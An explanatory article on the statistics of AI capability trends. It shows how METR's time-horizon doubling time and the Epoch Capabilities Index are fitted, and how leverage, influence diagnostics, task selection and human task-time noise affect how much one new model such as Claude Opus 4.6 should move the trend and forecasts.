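# How much the newest data point should change a fitted AI capability trend

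## What is being refitted when a new model is measured

A capability trend is a line or curve that researchers fit to measurements of successive AI models, plotting a score of ability against release date. The slope gives the speed of progress, and extending the line gives a rough forecast. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and scores them by the length of the tasks they can do. After METR tests a new model, METR or someone else refits the trend with the extra point and announces a new figure for the speed. How much one more model should change that figure depends on the two separate fits that produce the trend.

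### From test runs to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's method. Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. They estimated most tasks' lengths by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks, they used researchers' estimates. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure.

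From these runs METR computes the model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The first of the two fits supplies this number. For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and fitting the curve means choosing the h and β that best match the observed successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

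In practice, the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.6 for each doubling of task length. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on about 80% of 24-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

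The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as how long the AI works on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of its measurements. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends a good deal on which tasks are in the suite.

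### From time horizons to a doubling time

The second fit takes the horizons of many models, converts each to a logarithm, and puts a straight line through them by date:

log₂ h = a + b · d

where d is the release date in years. The method is ordinary least squares, which picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. With logarithms to base 2, the slope b is in doublings per year, and the doubling time follows directly:

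doubling time in months = 12 / b

A slope of 3 doublings a year means the horizon doubles every 4 months and grows eightfold in a year. Someone who fits natural logarithms has to divide the slope by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, before using the formula. A straight line on this plot means the doubling time is constant, so the trend is exponential. Whether the line should bend upward is a separate dispute.

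The trend fitted to METR's original data had a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, which is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical review of the METR plot, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress that the first fit, which uses logistic curves, does not use release dates. Nothing in those curves makes the horizons line up by date, so the regularity of the growth is an empirical finding.

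Doubling times are awkward to compare because they are reciprocals of the trend's slope. A fall from 7 months to 6 adds about 0.3 doublings a year to the slope, whereas a fall from 4 months to 3 adds a full doubling a year, more than three times as much. It is therefore safer to do the arithmetic in slopes and convert to doubling times at the end.

The second fit also discards information from the first. The first fit gives each horizon a margin of error, often a wide one, but the second uses ordinary least squares, which takes only the central value and gives every model the same weight. This does limited harm to the slope because much of the error is common to all the models. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks, every horizon comes out too long, and the line moves up without tilting. Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than any single horizon for this reason.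 *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, supports this. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, an error that affects only the newest model does tilt the line.

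### Residuals, counted in doublings

A residual is the distance between a measured point and the trend line. Suppose, for example, that six models came out four months apart, with the horizons below.

| Model | Release month | Measured horizon | Horizon on the fitted line | Residual (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15 min | 15 min | 0 |
| B | 4 | 36 min | 30 min | +0.25 |
| C | 8 | 50 min | 1 h | −0.25 |
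| D | 12 | 1 h 41 min | 2 h | −0.25 |
| E | 16 | 4 h 45 min | 4 h | +0.25 |
| F | 20 | 8 h | 8 h | 0 |

The least-squares line through these points has a slope of 3 doublings a year, so the doubling time is 4 months. A seventh model, G, then comes out in month 24. The old line predicted 16 hours for G, but the test measured 32. G's residual from the old line is therefore +1 doubling, four times the largest residual among the first six models.

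Comparing the residuals in hours would be useless. G is 16 hours above the line and B is six minutes above it, but most of that difference only reflects how much longer all horizons had become by month 24. On a logarithmic plot, the ratio of measured to expected horizon is what matters, and the simplest unit for it is a doubling: twice the expected horizon is +1, and half of it is −1. Multiplying a residual by the doubling time also gives how far ahead of schedule a model is. G is one doubling, or four months, early. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same conversion to the gap between 50% and 80% reliability. It counts the gap as two doublings, so at METR's original pace of seven months per doubling, in 14 months a new model should succeed 80% of the time at what a model can now do half the time.

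A doubling of task length does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models from the models' own results, and compared this difficulty with the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of that time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. This mostly affects the older part of the record, because the best models of 2026 are well past the flat stretch. For them, the doubling is a reasonable unit, at least up to the lengths where the suite has enough tasks to check.

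### The other trend: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons come from one suite of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many existing benchmarks into one score. It draws on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, on one common scale. In the illustration given by *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), a test-taker of ability 4 has an even chance on a question of difficulty 4. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the version behind the ECI, in which the "questions" are whole benchmarks:

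score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as before, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

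METR's logistic curve has the same form, but METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance from human working time, whereas the ECI estimates difficulty from the models' scores. The ECI can therefore include almost any benchmark, but its scale has no natural units. On Epoch's published scale, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, a two-point lead that means very little on its own.

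The second stage again fits a straight line by date, but to the scores themselves, because the capability scale already behaves like a logarithm. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They also found that capability tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well (R² of 0.85). By their conversion formula, 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon doubling time of about four months, although the paper's main text rounds it to five.

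Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI, and people refit its trend too. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AECI scores had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The cause remains uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

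### Seven months, then 3.6

In March 2025, METR's headline doubling time was about seven months. By November 2026 it had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The slope rose from 1.7 to 3.3 doublings a year, so yearly growth rose from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 10.

Progress appears to have roughly doubled in speed, and much of that change is probably real, but the doubling time also moves when nothing about the models has changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update with a revised set of tasks, gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024. November's 3.6 months would suggest that progress slowed during 2026 if compared with the 89 days, but that it sped up by almost 80%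 if compared with the 196 days. Between January and November, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, in March 2026.

There are also two kinds of noise. Measurement error is the gap between a model's estimated capability and the value that unlimited testing on the same kind of task would give. Scatter around the trend is real variation among models, some of which would fall above or below any smooth line even if the tests were perfect. Model G's extra doubling could be either kind of noise or the first sign of a steeper trend, and the residual alone isn't enough to determine which.

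Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which was only two and a half months older. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her January forecast already much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. At the lower end, Opus 4.6 would have been hardly better than Opus 4.5.

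## How far the last point can move the line

An imprecise estimate, like the one for Opus 4.6, affects the doubling time only as much as that one point can change the slope of the fitted line. Ordinary least squares weights every model's squared residual equally, but a model released near the middle of the record has almost no effect on the slope, while one released at either end can have a large effect. A newly measured model is nearly always at the end.

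### Leverage depends only on the date

A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data, the point at the average release date and the average log horizon. It works like a plank on a pivot. A push at the pivot lifts the plank without tilting it, and the farther out the push comes, the more it tilts the plank. Leverage puts a number on this:

h = 1/N + (x − x̄)² / S

Here N is the number of models in the fit, x is the release date of the model in question, x̄ is the average release date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of all N dates from x̄. The result, h, lies between 0 and 1. If the model's measured horizon had been one doubling longer, the fitted line at its release date would be h doublings higher.

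The leverage formula doesn't use the measured horizon. Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this by noting that a regression about economic mobility and one about Bigfoot sightings would have the same leverages if they had the same x-values. Anyone can therefore calculate the next AI model's leverage once it has a release date, before METR has run any tasks.

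If the releases are evenly spaced, the newest and oldest models are equally far from the average date and tie for the highest leverage. The formula then simplifies to (4N − 2) / (N(N + 1)) for both, a little under 4/N. If releases have become more frequent over time, the average date is closer to the new end, and the oldest model has the highest leverage. This is true of METR's full record, where GPT-2, from 2019, is much older than the other models. But GPT-2 entered the fit only once, while METR added models to its public page on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, mostly at or near the new end.

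Revisions at the old end can matter just as much. When METR moved to its revised task suite in January 2026, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. With one end lower and the other higher, the line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. (The two fits also used slightly different sets of models.)

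A high-leverage point moves the fitted line much only if it is also out of line with the other points. Penn State's *Influential Points*, a lesson from a regression course, starts with 20 points whose fitted slope is 5.12 and adds one more, far to the right. In one version, the extra point has a leverage of 0.36 and roughly follows the pattern of the others, and the slope hardly moves, to 4.93. In another, its leverage is slightly lower, 0.31, but it lies far below the pattern, and the slope drops to 3.32. The University of Georgia's *Unusual and Influential Data* gives a rule of thumb that influence on the coefficients is leverage times discrepancy, where discrepancy means how far the point is out of line with the rest.

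### Adding one point to an old line

The rule of thumb has an exact version for a trend line. Suppose we fit a line with slope b to n old models. A new model comes out d years after their average release date, and its measured horizon is r doublings above the old line. Let Sxx be the spread of the old dates, again measured as the sum of their squared distances from their average.

The least-squares slope is a ratio. Its denominator is the spread of the dates, and its numerator is the sum, over all models, of each date's distance from the average date times that model's height above the average log horizon. For the old models the numerator equals b · Sxx. The new model stands b·d + r above the old average, since the old line climbs b·d in d years and the model is another r above it. Including it adds k·d² to the denominator and k·d·(b·d + r) to the numerator. The factor k = n/(n + 1) is slightly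 below 1 because the averages themselves shift toward the new point. Dividing gives

new slope = (b·Sxx + k·d·(b·d + r)) / (Sxx + k·d²) = b + k·d·r / (Sxx + k·d²)

and dividing the top and bottom of the last fraction by k gives

change in slope = d·r / ((1 + 1/n)·Sxx + d²)

The change in slope is proportional to r, so a new model exactly on the old line does not change it, whatever the model's leverage. More old models or a longer record increase Sxx, which makes the change smaller.

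Suppose ten measurements, 0.2 years apart, lie exactly on a line of 3 doublings a year, so that the doubling time is 4.0 months. An eleventh model comes out 0.2 years after the tenth and lands one doubling above the line. The old dates run from 0 to 1.8 years, with an average of 0.9 and a spread of 3.3. The new model is at 2.0 years, so d is 1.1, and the slope changes by

1.1 × 1 / (1.1 × 3.3 + 1.21) = 1.1 / 4.84 = 0.23 doublings a year

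The slope becomes 3.23 and the doubling time 3.7 months. Adding a model with twice the expected horizon shortens the doubling time by about nine days, even though the new point looks startling on a plot.

With only five old points, the same surprise changes the slope much more. The old dates now run from 0 to 0.8, d is 0.6 and Sxx is 0.4, so the slope rises by 0.6 / (1.2 × 0.4 + 0.36), or 0.71 doublings a year. The doubling time falls to 3.2 months.

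| Old points | Leverage of the new point | New slope (doublings a year) | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 3.71 | 3.2 months |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.23 | 3.7 months |
| 20 | 0.18 | 3.06 | 3.9 months |

As the number of models grows, the newest one's effect on the slope shrinks faster than its leverage. For evenly spaced releases with a gap of g years, the slope changes by 6r / (g·N·(N + 1)), where N includes the new model. Doubling the number of models at the same spacing roughly halves the leverage of the newest one but divides its effect on the slope by nearly four, because the record then spans about twice as much time and contains twice as many models.

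METR's January 2026 revision covered 11 models that were state of the art when they came out. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had only six models for the separate 2024–2025 trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's paper, and said they had much less confidence in it than in the long-run trend. Their early experiments show why, since models from 2023 onward gave a doubling time of about six months, while those from 2024 alone gave about three. The team responded by writing very short tasks to test GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the record back to 2019.

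These figures are for a straight line. More flexible curves give the end points more leverage. With a quadratic, the last of 11 evenly spaced points has a leverage of 0.58 instead of 0.32. If the line has a bend, its later slope depends only on the later models.

### From the refitted line to a forecast date

People usually refit a trend to estimate when AI will reach some level. Suppose the target is 8 doublings above the old line's level at the new model's release date. That is about the distance from a 40-minute horizon to a horizon of one working month. At 3 doublings a year, the wait is 8/3 years, or 32 months.

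Refitting changes the wait in two ways, since the line becomes steeper and is also higher at the new model's date. The rise in level there is the leverage times the residual, h·r, so

wait in months = 12 · (8 − h·r) / new slope

With ten old points, the line rises by 0.32 doublings. That leaves 7.68 doublings to go at 3.23 a year, so the wait falls to 28.6 months. With five old points, the wait falls to 24.2 months. The same model with the same horizon therefore moves the forecast date earlier by about three and a half months or almost eight, depending only on how many earlier models are in the fit.

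Alternatively, the whole trend may have moved up by one doubling, for example after a one-off improvement in training methods, and will continue at the old slope. At 3 doublings a year, the remaining 7 would then take 28 months. This kind of rise brings every target closer by one doubling time, here 4 months, however far away the target is. A steeper slope brings distant targets forward by more than near ones.

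| Reading of the new point | Wait for 8 doublings | Wait for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and keep the old line | 32.0 months | 80.0 months |
| Raise the level by one doubling, same slope | 28.0 months | 76.0 months |
| Refit with ten old points | 28.6 months | 73.2 months |
| Refit with five old points | 24.2 months | 62.9 months |

For the nearer target, it hardly matters whether one refits the line to all 11 points or shifts it up without changing the slope. The two methods give the same date for a target 10 doublings away and different dates beyond that. With five old points, they agree at 3 doublings, and beyond that the refit gives the earlier date. Most of the targets people care about are more than 3 doublings away, so with a short record the forecast depends heavily on whether the extra doubling belongs to the level or the slope, and one can't tell which from a single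 point.

Kwa and colleagues made the same comparison with real data. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the wait would be 4.8 years longer, but if o1's true horizon were half as long, the wait would be only 0.6 years longer.

Errors that shift every horizon by the same factor therefore change forecasts fairly little. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises METR's horizons by 28% to 47%. If every horizon rose by that much, with a doubling time of four months, every forecast date would come 1.4 to 2.2 months earlier. The same analysis identifies a possible error that would affect horizons unequally, and the public data can't rule it out. If METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, the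 human times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, which could change the doubling time.

### Equal errors in slope, unequal errors in doubling time

Suppose the new model had landed one doubling below the line instead of above it. The slope would change by the same amount in the other direction, but the doubling time would change by more. With ten old points, the doubling time would rise from 4.0 months to 4.3 instead of falling to 3.7. With five, it would rise to 5.3 months instead of falling to 3.2. The wait for 8 doublings would lengthen from 32 months to 36 with ten old points and to almost 45 with five. Symmetric noise in the slope therefore makes forecast dates range further on the late side than on the early side.

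Suppose the newest of 11 evenly spaced models had the same interval as Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a central estimate of 12 hours, exactly on a line with a four-month doubling time. If its true horizon were 5.3 hours, refitting the line with that value would give a doubling time of 4.4 months. If it were 66 hours, the doubling time would be 3.4 months. With five earlier models instead of ten, the range would be from 5.6 months to 2.5. The other models' horizons are held fixed, so both ranges come entirely from uncertainty about the newest model.

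The change in the doubling time also depends on how long it was to begin with. For small changes, the doubling time in months changes by roughly the change in slope, in doublings a year, times the square of the doubling time, divided by 12. An extra 0.23 doublings a year shortens METR's original seven months by 25 days, but Kinniment and colleagues' 3.6 months by only seven days. Because the trend has become steeper, refits now move the announced figure less, even when the slope is just as uncertain as before, so a series of announcements that differ by a week or so can look more settled than it is.

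Percentages can mislead in the same way. When METR revised its trend since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which METR described as progress about 20% more rapid. The doubling time is about 21% shorter, but the slope rose from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8, an increase of 26%.

### How the refit hides a bad point

A natural way to look for a bad measurement is to fit the line and see which point lies far from it. This works poorly for the newest model because the line has already moved toward it. After the refit, the point's residual is no longer r but

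(1 − h) · r

With ten old points, a model that was one doubling above the old line is only 0.68 doublings above the line refitted to include it. With five old points, it is 0.48 doublings above. More generally, according to Carnegie Mellon's notes, if the noise has variance σ², the residual at a point with leverage h has variance σ²(1 − h), so residuals tend to be small at high-leverage points. A large residual at a high-leverage point is therefore more of a warning than one of the same size in the middle of the record.

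An extreme example from Penn State has four points. The first three, at x = 1, 2 and 3, rise steadily from 2.1 to 5.2, and the fourth, at x = 10, is at 2.1. The line through the first three predicts 16.1 at x = 10, so the fourth point is 14 units too low. But its leverage is 0.97, so when a line is fitted to all four points, its residual is only −0.42. Two of the first three points have residuals several times as large.

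Model G, the invented model that came out a full doubling above the line through models A to F, shows a milder version of the same effect. Its leverage is 0.46, and adding it to the fit raises the slope from 3 to 3.32 doublings a year, for a doubling time of 3.6 months. G is only 0.54 doublings above the refitted line, while D is now 0.39 below it and F, which was exactly on the old line, is 0.36 below. G no longer stands out much, because the steeper line passes closer to it and makes earlier models appear to underperform.

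Standard software does little to correct the impression. Many programs divide each residual by its expected size, which they estimate from the scatter around the refitted line. G inflates that scatter, so its result is only 1.8, below the value of 2 at which the statistics package Minitab flags an observation.

Automatic checks on leverage don't help either. The leverages in a straight-line fit add up to 2, so the average is 2/N. A common rule flags points with more than three times the average, and a stricter version flags those with more than twice. The newest of N evenly spaced models has less than twice the average for any N, so neither rule will flag it. The rules are good at finding points with unusual dates, and the latest model in a regular series doesn't have one.

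### Refitting without the point

The remedy is a leave-one-out refit, which drops each model in turn, fits the line to the rest, and compares the dropped model with that line. For the newest model, this gives the old line, and the model's distance from it is the r used above. The refitting can be skipped, because dividing the model's ordinary residual by 1 − h gives the same number. For Penn State's fourth point, the residual is −0.42 and 1 − h is 0.03, which gives −14.

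Leaving out each model in turn shows whether the newest one has an unusually large effect on the trend. The doubling time is 3.6 months with every model included. Leaving out any one of A to F gives between 3.5 and 3.7 months. Leaving out G gives 4.0, so the estimate is below four months only when G is included.

DFBETA and DFBETAS are two standard measures of such refits. DFBETA is the change in a coefficient when one point joins the fit. Adding G changes the slope by 0.32 doublings a year. To judge whether that is large, statisticians use DFBETAS, which divides the change by the slope's standard error, calculated from the scatter of the other points. For G it is 2.3, and a Pomona College summary of these diagnostics treats anything above 1 as influential in a data set of moderate size. The ten-point example would have an infinite DFBETAS because its old points have no scatter, which never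 happens in real trends.

Cook's distance covers the whole line instead of a single coefficient. It adds up the squared changes in all the fitted values when one point drops out and scales them by the noise. For a straight line it reduces to

D = h·r² / (2s²)

where s² is the sum of the squared residuals around the full fit, divided by N − 2. The formula again multiplies leverage by surprise, with the surprise squared. For G, s² is 0.157 and D is about 1.5. By the rule of thumb in LibreTexts' *Outliers leverage and influence*, values above 0.5 indicate some influence and values above 1 a clearly influential point.

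G's high influence is not a reason to delete it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's notes, the best reason to delete a point is that its value is wrong and can't be corrected, and the next best is that it belongs to a different population from the one under study. If progress has sped up, the change should appear first in the newest model, so routinely dropping influential new points would delay the detection of every real acceleration. Penn State advises running the analysis with and without the point and reporting both results if they differ materially. For G, that means reporting 3.6 months with it and 4.0 without. Another option is to weight models by how precisely METR has measured them, which would reduce G's influence if its estimate were imprecise.

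Published confidence intervals don't replace reporting both fits. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval around their headline doubling time by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs while keeping the same models. That interval reflects how the estimate might change with other tasks, but not how much the slope depends on any one model. Their separate analysis of forecast dates also resampled the models.

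Leave-one-out refits can also miss an error that several neighbouring points share, because removing one of them changes little while the others hold the line in place. METR corrected an error of this kind in March 2026. It was in the regularization of the logistic curves, a penalty that keeps the fitted parameters from becoming extreme. Fixing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less (METR, 2026).

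Suppose that in the example with 11 evenly spaced models, the last three horizons were each too long by 0.32 doublings, which a 20% reduction would correct, and the other eight were accurate. The fit would give a doubling time of 3.78 months instead of the true 4.0. Leaving out the newest model would raise it only to 3.80.

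## How precise a single model's measurement is

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, in February 2026. Eleven days later, after METR corrected the regularization mistake, the same test runs gave 11 hours 59 minutes. The difference of 0.28 doublings is small compared with the corrected figure's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

A March 2026 METR research note examines other choices that could change its horizon estimates. Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model at the time, and most of these choices affected it more than the other models. The table gives Opus 4.6's horizon under several of them, each calculated from the same runs or a subset of those runs.

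| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Difference (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| With the regularization mistake | 14 h 30 min | +0.28 |
| Corrected | 11 h 59 min | 0 |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | −0.41 |
| Same steepness of curve for all models | about 8 h 20 min | −0.52 |
| Adjusted for noise in human task times | 7 h 38 min | −0.65 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −0.74 |
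| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | −1.17 |

All the alternative analyses give a shorter horizon than the corrected figure. Their effects overlap, so they can't be added together, and none of them is clearly the right one.

### Which tasks are in the suite

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error. A horizon should describe a model's performance on a whole kind of work, but METR can test the model on only about 230 tasks, and another 230 of the same kind would give a different horizon. METR estimates that the choice often changes the horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

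A rough calculation gives the same figure. Task lengths in the suite run from one second to 30 hours, nearly 17 doublings, which makes 13 or 14 tasks per doubling. Similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together, so suppose they are worth 8 independent tasks per doubling, and that a model either solves a task or doesn't. When a model's horizon doubles, its success curve moves one doubling to the right, and it should solve 8 more tasks. But luck also affects how many it solves. A task with success probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of that number, and over the whole curve these contributions sum to 8/β, where β is again the steepness of the curve. If β is 0.5, the variance is 16, and the standard deviation, the typical size of the error, is 4 tasks. Four tasks are worth half a doubling. For k independent tasks per doubling, the formula is

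standard deviation in doublings = 1 / √(k · β)

A 95% interval extends about two standard deviations each way, which here is a factor of two. Halving the error would take four times as many tasks.

Results on METR's older suite of 170 tasks are also consistent with a model's horizon doubling for about every eight additional tasks it completes. A reader commenting on *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, pointed out that Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5, although their average scores were 75% and 70%. That five-point difference is equivalent to eight or nine of the 170 tasks.

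The critique concentrates on the 14 tasks in that suite that take people between one and four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 had their horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes, although it succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It failed all six tasks between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, which shifted the whole curve to the left. According to the critique, one or two extra successes would lengthen a horizon significantly. At eight tasks to a doubling, two more successes lengthen it by about 19%, which matters when ranking models but is well within the measurement error for any one model.

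Opus 4.6 is a more serious case. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but 34 of the 228 are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of long machine-learning tasks in which the model optimises something. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' horizons by 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%.

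Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised answers to the ones from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 also seems to be unusually good at optimisation in general. METR therefore treats the gap as an illustration of how much a few tasks can matter. The gap is 0.74 doublings, or about three months of progress if horizons double every four months.

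### The steepness of the success curve

METR's logistic curve has only two parameters, the horizon and the steepness, so results on very short tasks can change the estimate for very long ones. Under a steep curve, a capable model should almost never fail a short task. Real models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower.

To measure the effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's record to show no failures on tasks under 15 minutes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon rose from about 1 hour 10 minutes to a little over two hours, and the implied β rose from about 0.41 to about 0.65.

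| Length of task | Success on the real curve (h = 12, β = 0.41) | Success on the altered curve (h = 9, β = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The two curves cross at about 5.5 hours. Beyond that point, the shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so it gives a longer horizon. Results on 30-hour tasks could show which curve is closer to the truth, but distinguishing a 37% success rate from a 24% one with any confidence would take more than 50 independent tasks of that length.

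METR also tried 11 other ways of estimating the success rate. One multiplies all predicted success rates by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has some chance of failure. Others use curves with a different shape, or no fixed shape. For Opus 4.6, the longest resulting 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the shortest. For recent models in general, the reasonable alternatives lowered the horizon by up to 35%. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model gave the best predictions, a result that Nguyen and Fithian later replicated. This method gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

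The regularization mistake also worked through the steepness. The fit should maximise L, the logarithm of the likelihood of the observed results, but METR's code instead maximised

10 · L − β²

The second term penalises steep curves, so all the fitted curves came out slightly too shallow. For a strong model, most tasks in the suite are shorter than the horizon, and a shallower curve through those results crosses 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, and the crossing tends to move to a shorter task length. The mistake therefore made the trend look steeper than it was. METR has since raised the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

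### How long the tasks take people

Each task's length is uncertain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it has no usable measurements for them. METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks, and compared expert estimates with measured times where it had both. About 80% of single attempt times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. The standard deviation is 1.1 doublings for one attempt and 1.5 doublings for an expert estimate. With four successful attempts, it falls from 1.1 to about 0.6.

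Errors of this kind don't average out among the longest tasks in the suite, because a task is more likely to be in that group if METR has overestimated its length. If a model solves a task that METR lists at 16 hours but that takes people six, the success enters the fit at 16 hours. Noise in the length estimates also weakens the measured relation between length and success, which flattens the fitted curve.

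The simpler of the two corrections METR tried treats every task listed as longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which shortens recent models' horizons by 10–15%. Some horizons still exceed eight hours, so gross overestimates of a few tasks' lengths can't be the main reason those horizons are so long.

The second correction, SIMEX (for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes as the noise grows, and extends that relation backward to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, it gives a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the standard estimate. But adding about as much noise as the data already contain left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others. METR says it can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60% for the best models.

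The adjustment also brings the estimates from the different curves closer together. The estimate from the curve with a common steepness falls by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, while the estimate from the original logistic curve falls by 36%, to nearly the same value. Noisy task lengths probably caused part of the apparent disagreement about the curve's shape.

METR concludes in its note that reasonable choices generally leave the horizon inside the published interval. This is barely true of Opus 4.6. With only the private tasks and the noise adjustment, its horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the interval's lower end, and two of the other curves give slightly shorter horizons.

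### Near the end of the suite

All of these problems grow as a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks. By early 2026, METR's suite was close to saturation, the point at which a test has too few tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

Long tasks are expensive to write, and paying several professionals to spend days on each one is even more expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 had measured human times. The estimate for a model with a long horizon therefore depends mostly on tasks whose lengths are educated guesses. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably, and failed every attempt at only five.

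The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Estimating the length at which a model fails half the time is easier when the suite includes tasks long enough that the model nearly always fails. The tasks extend almost five doublings past a one-hour horizon, but only 1.3 doublings past a 12-hour horizon. Opus 4.6's fitted success rate is still 37% at 30 hours, and the curve beyond that point is extrapolated.

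Extending the calculation with 8 independent tasks per doubling gives an idea of how fast the error grows. Suppose the tasks are evenly spread up to 30 hours and then stop, that the true β is 0.5, and that the fit has to estimate β along with the horizon, as METR's does. The usual large-sample formula for logistic regression then gives these errors:

| True horizon | Standard deviation (doublings) | 95% range, each way |
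|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.53 | factor of 2.1 |
| 4 hours | 0.61 | factor of 2.3 |
| 12 hours | 0.78 | factor of 2.9 |
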